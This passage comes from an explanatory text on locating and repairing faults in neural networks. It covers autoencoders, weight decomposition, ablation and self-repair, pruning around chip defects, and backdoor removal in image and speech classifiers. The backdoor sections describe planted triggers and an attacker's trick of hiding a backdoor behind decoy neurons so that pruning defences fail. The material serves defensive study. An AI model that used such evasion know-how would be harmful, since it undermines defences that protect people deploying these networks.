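One way to look for better parts is to decompose the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. A *transcoder* instead predicts a layer's output from its input, using many units of which only a few are active at once.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activations loses a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million directions for a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. It is also doubtful how many of the directions are features of the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more units, the number in use grew roughly in proportion, because broad units split into narrower ones. Shi and colleagues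 report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The greater difficulty for a repairer is that these methods describe activations or build a substitute for part of the network. Deleting a transcoder's unit changes the transcoder, and it may not be clear which of the original weights to change to get the same effect. A repairer can remove an autoencoder's direction from the real activations, but this is the same kind of cut as in the triangle, with the same risk to overlapping features. A direction may also have a convincing description even though the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues point out that supporting a claim that a feature explains behaviour requires intervening and measuring what changed.

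#### Taking the weights apart

Researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire, two organisations that study the inner workings of AI models, began in 2025 to decompose the weights themselves. In *parameter decomposition*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term, or *subcomponent*, measures how much of the direction v is in the layer's input and writes a corresponding amount of the direction u to the layer's output. The small remainder Δ makes the sum exact. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

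Any matrix has countless decompositions of this kind, so the method needs further conditions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should use as few of them as possible. Finally, removing any combination of the unused subcomponents must not change the output. An auxiliary network learns to predict which subcomponents each input needs.

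The condition must cover every combination because two subcomponents may have large effects that cancel out. Removing either one would then change a lot, but removing both would change nothing. A test that always removed all the unused subcomponents together would wrongly count both as unused. So during training, Bushnaq and colleagues remove random selections of the supposedly unused subcomponents, wholly or partly, and also search for the selection that does the most harm.

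They applied this method to all the weight matrices in their 67-million-parameter language model except those that convert words into numbers and back. These 24 matrices split into about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average token needed 205. In a separate check, they varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of parts depends on how many units the researcher supplies, so this result is better evidence of real structure than transcoders offer.

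The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents in place and the remainder left out, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 when the researchers removed random amounts of the subcomponents that were supposedly unnecessary for a given input, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 under various rules for removing all or nearly all of them. These increases are numerically small, but the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 3.02 after 8%.

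Deliberately chosen removals did far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst selection of unneeded subcomponents, the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessary, because the search exploits slight interference that rarely matters. A repairer will normally remove a few parts, not the worst possible combination. Still, a part that is unneeded on an input when removed alone or at random may not be safe to remove in every combination.

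Some subcomponents cannot be separated from the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text "< u , v" and studied its prediction of the closing bracket, which had a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because that subcomponent sets the typical size of the activations for much of what follows. Removing the other output subcomponents they had traced in the same layer only lowered the probability to 0.498. Some networks even depend almost entirely on single weights.

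Two subcomponents in other layers were much more specific. Removing both cut the probability of the bracket to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing symbols. This is consistent with the two parts selecting the type of bracket, though the figures come from one prediction on one prompt. These two were also only a small part of the mechanism. A set of 14 subcomponents could reproduce the prediction with all the others off, but failed completely when the researchers switched back on some of the others, chosen to disrupt the prediction. The model also predicts the bracket directly after the "u", with less confidence, and the set chosen to withstand such tests for that prediction had 162 subcomponents. Deletion tests can also understate what a part does, because later parts sometimes compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair.

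The closest thing to a repair in this work is an edit that Bushnaq and colleagues made by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its output direction so that it would strongly favour the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions. For comparison, they trained LoRA modules for the same task. A module trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in text generally. With only ten examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them.

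These results support a modest form of modularity, in which many pieces of the weights matter only on some inputs. They don't prove that networks in general have it, because the method assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs and finds the decomposition that best fits this assumption. The model was also tiny by current standards. Two further methods from 2026 are meant to make decomposition more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* looks only for the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs, which reduces the computation and suits a repairer who already knows which inputs the network fails on. *Weights Read and Write Features* ties each subcomponent more closely to the activations it takes in and produces.

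#### Separating memorised text from reasoning

A cruder decomposition works on a much larger model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model by *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. They expected the directions behind memorised passages to look flat when averaged over a lot of text.

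A single memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in the weights, but each passage is sensitive in its own direction. Suppose that 100 passages each have a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other passage uses, and that all of them also have a curvature of 10 in a shared direction. Averaged over the 100 passages, the curvature is only 1 in each of the individual directions but still 10 in the shared one.

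To find the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix, they recorded the main patterns vj among the inputs, the main patterns ui among the gradients at the output, and the strength of each pattern. Each pair of patterns defines a matrix uivjᵀ, and the product of their strengths estimates its curvature. The researchers rewrote the weights as a sum of these matrices, kept those with the highest curvature until they reached 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three matrices in the neuron blocks of three layers. The method uses gradients to choose what to delete but doesn't train the model with them.

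Before the flat directions were deleted, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word; afterwards, it could complete 3.4%. On historical quotations that were not used to tune the method, its score fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which trains a mask on examples of memorised text, did almost as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. Deleting the flat directions therefore removed memorised text in general, including passages that were not used for tuning.

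The edit also reduced the model's performance on other tasks. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.04 to 22.84. On the tests that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the model kept 95–106% of its earlier accuracy in logical reasoning and 93–99% in answering questions about a text in front of it, but only 74–86% in recalling facts from memory and 66–74% in mathematics. Recall of rare facts declined most, and accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as before, including the final sum of 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

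The researchers aren't sure why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use, so the loss looks flat there when averaged across tasks. In either case, the split is between widely shared and narrowly used directions, so deleting memorised text will also delete some skills that depend on the narrowly used ones.

The same method did better on an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. The share of wrong labels that the classifier repeated fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The narrow directions in this classifier seem to have held little that was useful. The separation was usually sharper in versions trained with stronger *weight decay*, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, so a training choice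 made for other reasons can make a network easier to divide.

Even the text that the edit suppressed may not be gone. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed it fully, and they expect that further training or other changes could bring some of it back. When they varied where in a passage the prompt began, the longest stretch they could recover grew from an average of 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

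## Locating the part responsible for a failure

Even in a network without clean boundaries between its parts, some parts contribute far more to a particular failure than others. Researchers usually find these parts by changing one part's output during a forward pass, without changing the weights, and measuring how the network's answer changes.

### Ablation, patching and causal tracing

Ablation replaces a part's output with something uninformative. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on the part's average output, so removing it can cause failures unrelated to the part's job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used averages instead. It studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be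 "Mary". The model ranks the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The researchers averaged each head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name appears twice. They traced most of the task to 26 heads, three of which, the *name movers*, copy the correct name to the output.

*Activation patching* copies a part's output from a correct run into a failing one. In the exclusive-or network with the dead neuron, the input (1,1) gives h3 = 0 and the answer 2, while the intact network gives h3 = 1. Copying that 1 into the broken run changes the answer to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is correct. Copying h1 or h2 changes nothing, because they have the same values in both runs.

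Copying a layer's complete output from a correct run into a faulty one corrects everything after that layer, if the later weights are intact. A successful patch at layer 20 shows only that the fault is at or before layer 20, so the repairer has to find the earliest layer at which patching works. Patching is most useful when a processor miscalculates, because comparing the file with an intact copy is enough to find damaged weights. For a learned defect there is no intact copy, so the correct run has to come from the same network with a different input. The two inputs should be as similar as possible, because the patch carries over every difference between them, including irrelevant ones.

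*Causal tracing* creates the failing run artificially. One example uses a sentence about the Space Needle, which a language model completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores the original output of one layer at one token, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual:

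tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, one output restored) − p(Seattle | noise).

If restoring the output raised the probability to 0.6, for example, the effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the model carries the information. Researchers often restore five or ten adjacent layers together, which makes the location less precise.

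### Total, direct and indirect effects

A part can influence the output directly or through later parts. Let z be the part's normal output and z̃ its replacement. The later parts produce m in the normal run and m̃ after the replacement. Y is the number we measure, such as the *logit* of the correct token (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects:

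total effect = Y(z̃, m̃) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z̃, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m̃) − Y(z, m).

Ordinary ablation measures a part's total effect on the output, including its effect through later parts. Measuring only the direct effect requires holding those later parts at their normal values. This is easy in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum, from which one can read each head's own contribution to the logit.

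Suppose part A adds 1 to the correct logit and a later part erases 70% of what A adds. The logit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and ablating A lowers it to 0. In another network, A also adds 1, but the later part is a backup that adds 0.7 only when A is missing.

| Later part | Logit with A | Logit without A | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eraser | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | +0.7 |
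| Backup | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1 | +0.7 |

The effects are identical, and in both networks ablating A makes it look less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests. (The total effect is the sum of the other two here, but it needn't be when parts interact in more complicated ways.) *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, which gives 0.7 for both networks. But only the network with the backup retains any of the correct answer, so a large self-repair figure doesn't mean that another part has taken over A's job.

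### How self-repair misleads ablation

Real models contain both kinds of later part. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, started copying the name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this case to two heads of a different kind, which normally suppress the name that the name movers promote. These heads suppress the name less when the name movers are no longer promoting it.

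McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 statements of fact. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer took over, which they named the Hydra effect. Later neuron layers also erased less of the logit, and this accounted for almost all the compensation at layer 23 of 32. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but this model was trained without it.

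Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, using ordinary text from the models' training data. They still found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, from hardly any to overcompensation by later parts, where the model predicted the token better without the head.

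Part of the compensation comes from simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. If S′ is the new size, the change in the logit for a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except this step, is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

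If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half of what the head contributed, so the head seems less important than it was, although no other part has changed what it does. Normalisation multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor (apart from constant terms), so it can't bring back a correct answer that has lost first place. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication. S/S′ also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small model, it was above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

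Much of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons that erased less than before. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens the researchers examined.

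*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that later layers in newer models counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. The researchers compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, most clearly in early layers. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause. GPT-2 has backup heads but shows no such reversal between layers, so the reversal can't fully explain self-repair. Most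 of the detailed results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is newer than the one McGrath and colleagues used but hardly larger.

The next layer almost completely cancels a small change to the stream along some directions and amplifies it by about half along others. It could therefore remove a correction added along one of the directions it cancels.

An engineer can't rely on self-repair to do a failed part's job on every input that needs it, because self-repair is usually incomplete and hard to predict. Some heads seem to have no backup at all. Rushing and Nanda mention heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The network also neither identifies nor corrects the fault during self-repair, which can even interfere with an engineer's repair. If the name movers caused an unwanted behaviour, the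 backup heads would still produce it after the name movers were removed.

Nobody knows why self-repair exists, given that no attention heads are removed from models in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts during training, which would favour networks that still work when a part fails. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. On this view, a later head can reduce the error left by a missing earlier one.

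A part can be responsible for a failure even if its total effect is small. To check for this, a repairer can also measure the part's direct effect, freeze the normalisation step during ablation, or remove suspected backups together with the main part. Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to find which parts matter, because a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial compensation.

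### Estimates from gradients and Shapley values

Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately takes 144 forward passes per input, and ablating every pair takes 10,296. A gradient gives an estimate for all the parts from one forward and one backward pass:

effect of replacing z by z̃ ≈ (z̃ − z) × ∂Y/∂z.

The formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line, so it works best for small changes. In the exclusive-or network at (1,1), the output falls by 1 for each unit that either input rises. The formula therefore gives an output of 2 when both inputs are set to 0, but the true output is 0 because h3 switches off halfway. Gradients can also miss a dead neuron, because the gradient for its incoming weights is zero even if those weights are why it is dead.

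*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, account for combinations of parts. A part's Shapley value is how much it raises the output when parts are added to the network one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the network with the backup, A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.3 if second, for an average of 0.65. The backup contributes 0.7 if first and 0 if second, for an average of 0.35. Ablating one part at a time would give 0.3 for A and 0 for the backup.

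The number of orders grows too fast for an exact calculation on a real network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass. Deep SHAP compares activations with those on reference inputs and treats each nonlinear step as linear, so it may not handle backups as well as the exact calculation does.

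The repair tool in this study, SHARPEN, computes these values for every activation in the faulty network and in a clean one. It ranks the layers by the average difference between the two networks, then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. A search program tries many small changes to the weights of the top-ranked neurons and scores them using forward passes, with penalties for lost accuracy and for large changes. Of the numbers of neurons tested, 20 gave the best result.

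The researchers tested SHARPEN on image classifiers with planted backdoors. In one classifier, the repair reduced the trigger's success rate from 97% of images to less than 1%, and accuracy fell by 0.6%. Repairing the same kind of backdoor in a larger classifier, VGG16, reduced accuracy by 11.3%. An older tool, CARE, which locates neurons by causal analysis, took more than nine hours to locate them in VGG16, compared with 12 seconds for SHARPEN. CARE's repairs then reduced the success of the backdoors in VGG16 by less than 2%, though on two smaller networks they usually removed nearly all of it.

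To find out whether the ranking mattered, the researchers also ran the search on randomly chosen neurons and on the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows how much each choice reduced the failure. (Adversarial images contain tiny changes designed to cause a mistake.)

| Failure | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
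| Mistakes on adversarial images | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial bias in an income predictor | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

Repairs to the image classifiers worked with good localisation and failed completely without it. In the income predictor, a much smaller network, even repairing randomly chosen neurons removed a third of the bias. The controls don't show that Shapley values are better than a simpler ranking, because the researchers didn't run the same search with another localisation method. In the fairness tests, the repairs still worked when they replaced the search program.

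A more serious limitation is that the method needs a clean network. The study explains its localisation using backdoors, where the clean network is the same classifier before the attack. Anyone who has that version can use it instead of repairing the attacked one. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) instead compare ordinary and adversarial inputs in a single network. Their system records which neurons are active on each kind of input and which connections carry the difference, then adjusts or switches off suspicious activations without changing any weights. They report that adjusting one layer improved accuracy under attack by an average of 55%, and that switching off a single neuron sometimes improved it by 20%.

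### Where a change would work

Localisation can mean finding where the network computes a behaviour, where the fault arose, or where a change would correct the failure. These are easy to confuse, and all three places can differ. Suppose that the output weight of h3 in the exclusive-or network changes from −2 to −1, so that the answer for (1,1) becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. All three neurons still have their correct values, so patching in their values from an intact copy of the network changes nothing. The fault is in the weight after h3. But deleting h1, which is intact, also corrects this answer, since 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, though it changes the answer for (1,0) from 1 to 0. A repairer who tested only the failing input might conclude that h1 was faulty.

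Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to edit a fact in a language model is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it could state correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit there worked. Their main analysis used ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing the weights of one layer. Its inventors had used causal tracing to choose the layer.

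Tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses, a task of little practical value. The results were similar with a second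 model, a second set of facts and a localisation method based on setting outputs to zero.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this is surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage. They also defend causal tracing as a way to answer the different question of where the model carries information. They credit it with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average. Their tests covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

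SHARPEN's repairs depended heavily on choosing the right neurons, which seems to conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, but the two studies looked for different things. Hase and colleagues traced the model's behaviour on facts it already had right, so there was no fault to find. In the backdoor tests, SHARPEN looked for differences between a faulty network and a clean one, which is much closer to locating the source of the fault. It also targeted small groups of neurons, while an edit to a whole layer can change many more weights. Someone repairing a network without a clean one for comparison will often have only the kind of evidence that failed to predict good edits in GPT-J. They would do better to treat that evidence as a list of candidate locations, try a change at several of them, and compare the results on inputs not used in the search.

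## Cutting out a faulty part

The simplest remedy for a suspect part is to remove it. Its wrong output then no longer reaches the rest of the network, but anything the part did correctly is also lost because nothing replaces it.

Suppose a hardware fault holds h3 in the exclusive-or network at 5 for every input. The output becomes h1 + h2 − 10, which is wrong in all four rows. Cutting h3 corrects three rows but gives 2 instead of 0 for (1,1), the same answers as with the dead neuron.

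| x1 | x2 | Correct y | h3 stuck at 5 | h3 set to zero | h3 set to its normal mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −8 | 2 | 1.5 |

### Zero or the mean

The average output that researchers use instead of zero in some ablation tests can also serve as a permanent replacement. If a neuron with output h feeds the next layer through a weight w, and the receiving neuron adds a constant b, the repairer replaces h by its mean μ and folds the result into the constant:

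wh + b becomes b′ = b + wμ.

The neuron can be removed once its average contribution, wμ, has been added to the bias of the next neuron, where μ is the mean of its output h and w is the weight connecting the two. Suppose h varies between 4 and 6 with a mean of 5, and w is 2. Setting h to zero without changing the bias would lower the next neuron's sum by between 8 and 12, while replacing h with its mean leaves an error of at most 2. If σ² is the variance of h, the average squared error is w²(μ² + σ²) with zero and w²σ² with the mean, and no other constant does better.

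The mean gives the lowest average squared error, but it can make more answers wrong than zero does. Over the four exclusive-or inputs, h3 has a mean of 1/4. Replacing h3 with this mean instead of zero lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.75, but it makes all four answers wrong, while zero leaves three exactly right. Zero is often the better choice for a neuron whose output is usually zero.

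The mean also has to come from when the part worked correctly. The stuck neuron's current mean is 5, and folding that value in would make the fault permanent. The repairer therefore needs activation records from before the fault or an intact copy to measure. For a learned defect, the mean can come from inputs the network handles correctly.

### Adjusting the remaining weights

A repairer can also change other weights to make up for a removal. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived a formula for this and called the method Optimal Brain Surgeon. It starts from a network whose weights w are at a minimum of the loss E. The gradient is zero there, so a small change δw raises the loss by about

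ΔE ≈ ½ δwᵀ H δw.

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes alone, and the others measure how the weights interact. Removing weight q means that entry q of δw must be −wq, while the other entries are free. To find the best values for them, we minimise

½ δwᵀ H δw + λ(δwq + wq),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that enforces the condition. Setting the derivative with respect to δw to zero gives Hδw + λeq = 0, where eq is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. So δw = −λH⁻¹eq. Entry q of this must equal −wq, which makes λ equal to wq / [H⁻¹]qq. The result is

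δw = −(wq / [H⁻¹]qq) H⁻¹eq and ΔE = wq² / (2[H⁻¹]qq).

With two weights, both equal to 1, and H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the inverse of H is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. Removing the first weight gives δw = −1.5 × (2/3, −1/3) = (−1, 0.5), so the second weight moves to 1.5. The loss rises by 1 / (2 × 2/3) = 0.75. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second would raise it by ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. The adjustment reduces the loss increase because the off-diagonal entries of H are nonzero. If they were 0, the formula would not change the second weight.

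The formula assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic between the old weights and the new ones, which becomes less plausible the larger the removed weight is. It also assumes that training reached a minimum. Hassibi and Stork estimate the Hessian H from first derivatives, which is accurate when the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The size of H is another obstacle, because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights.

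Optimal Brain Surgeon worked well on small networks. Hassibi and Stork trained an exclusive-or network with nine weights and used three methods to choose one to delete. Choosing the smallest weight, or ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H, removed a necessary weight, and further training couldn't bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight and adjusted the others, which kept the error at zero. On three small classification problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy.

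In those tests the method could remove the weight that mattered least, but a repair has to remove the faulty one. A damaged network also isn't at a minimum, so the repairer needs wq and H from before the damage. A repairer who knows the original wq would normally just write it back, so the adjustment is most useful when the hardware can't use that value, for example because a memory cell is stuck. The method can also hold a weight at a constant other than zero. If the first weight in the example sticks at 0.5, the formula moves the second to 1.25, and the loss rises by about 0.19 instead of 0.25. For a backdoor, the repairer would have to compute H on clean data, because otherwise the adjustment would tend to preserve the backdoor as well.

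Adjusting the output weights cannot repair the exclusive-or network after h3 is removed. For inputs of 0 and 1, h1 and h2 equal x1 and x2, and no weighted sum of those plus a constant gives exclusive-or. Changing two incoming weights does repair it. With h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), the sum h1 + h2 is correct for all four input pairs. The two remaining neurons are therefore enough, but only if they compute different functions of the inputs than before, and a formula designed for small changes may not find the weights this requires.

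### Pruning around defective multipliers

Chips that run neural networks can have permanent defects, and removing weights has worked well against these defects without any knowledge of what the weights do. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated a chip modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. Its core is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Each multiplier multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to its neighbour. The researchers inserted faults that permanently hold a signal inside a multiplier at 0 or 1. Four faulty multipliers out of about 65,000 cut a speech recogniser's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%, because the faults often hit the high-order bits and caused very large errors.

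Each weight is assigned to a fixed multiplier in the grid. In a fully connected layer, the weight with indices i and j goes to column i mod 256 and row j mod 256. A test after manufacture shows which multipliers are broken, and these assignments then show which weights are affected. In a layer of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, each multiplier handles between 49 and 64 of them. Zhang and colleagues added a bypass to each multiplier so that the running sum skips a broken one, which has the same effect as setting all its weights to zero. Loading a zero into the broken multiplier would not be enough, because the fault could still corrupt the sum as it passes through. The bypasses enlarge the chip by about 9% and don't slow it down.

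The speech recogniser and a network that reads handwritten digits lost almost no accuracy with bypasses alone when up to 25% of the multipliers were faulty. Cutting out about 16,000 multipliers did far less harm than leaving four broken ones in use. At 50%, both networks needed retraining to get close to their normal accuracy. The accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, fell much more as faults increased, and even with retraining it lost 8% when half the multipliers were faulty. One reason is that the chip runs convolutional layers in such a way that bypassing a single multiplier removes a whole channel of a filter.

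Retraining AlexNet took at most about an hour, and with a quarter of the multipliers faulty, stopping after 12 minutes reduced accuracy only slightly. But each chip has a different pattern of defects, so the network must be retrained for each one. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the defects date from manufacture and that a test has located them all; they left faults from ageing to later work. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) states that pruning often reduces a network's capacity, especially in small networks where every weight matters. Its own method also trains the network, using a form of fine-tuning that includes the faulty values in the gradient calculation. Spare circuits avoid the loss of capacity but need extra hardware.

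### Pruning neurons that carry a backdoor

A backdoor seems to be the learned defect best suited to removal, because the repairer doesn't need to keep any of its behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that a backdoor often occupies neurons that are inactive on normal inputs. The hand-built neuron h4 in the exclusive-or network is an extreme case, since it fires only when 20 extra inputs are all 1.

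The defender runs clean inputs through the network, which takes only forward passes, and records each neuron's average activation. The defender then removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active and stopping when accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by more than 4%. Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks with backdoors. The attack's success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's result, fell from 99% to 0% in face recognition and from 77% to 13% in speech recognition. For traffic signs, where any wrong classification counted as a success, it fell from 98% to 35%. The backdoors stopped working only after 68–82% of the layer's neurons were removed, so the layer evidently had a lot of spare capacity.

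Inactivity on clean inputs is weak evidence that a neuron is part of a backdoor. If the clean inputs for the exclusive-or network left out (1,1), h3 would look as inactive as h4, and the defender would delete both. With this rule, the defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate function that the clean inputs rarely activate.

An attacker who expects pruning can get round it. Liu and colleagues did this by training a clean network, removing its silent neurons and training the backdoor into the rest. They then put the silent neurons back as decoys, with their constants lowered to keep them silent. Pruning removes the decoys first and reaches the backdoor only when it starts removing neurons the network needs for clean inputs. In face recognition, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In speech recognition, reducing the attack's success to 13% lowered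 accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning isn't enough and added a round of fine-tuning. Across both kinds of attack, the combination left success rates of 0% for faces, at most 2% for speech and 29–37% for traffic signs, but fine-tuning is a form of retraining.

#### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. Slightly changing each neuron's weights, in the direction that most harms performance on clean images, makes a backdoored network fail sooner than a clean one. The backdoored network also tends to give the attacker's chosen answer even without the trigger, probably because the changes activate the neurons that carry the backdoor.

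The method gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its incoming weights. It then solves

minimise over m: αL(m ⊙ w) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w).

L is the loss on clean images, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own number, and the maximum is over all changes δ between −ε and ε. (The full version also perturbs the neurons' constants.) The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favours masks that leave it stable under the worst changes. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, then removed every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. They kept the removed neurons' constants, because deleting them would reduce accuracy further, and noted that the next layer can absorb them. This is the same folding step as with the mean, but with a different constant.

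They tested it on an image classifier with 4,810 neurons, using 500 clean images. The table gives averages over six attacks.

| Repair | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Pruning of silent neurons, then fine-tuning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

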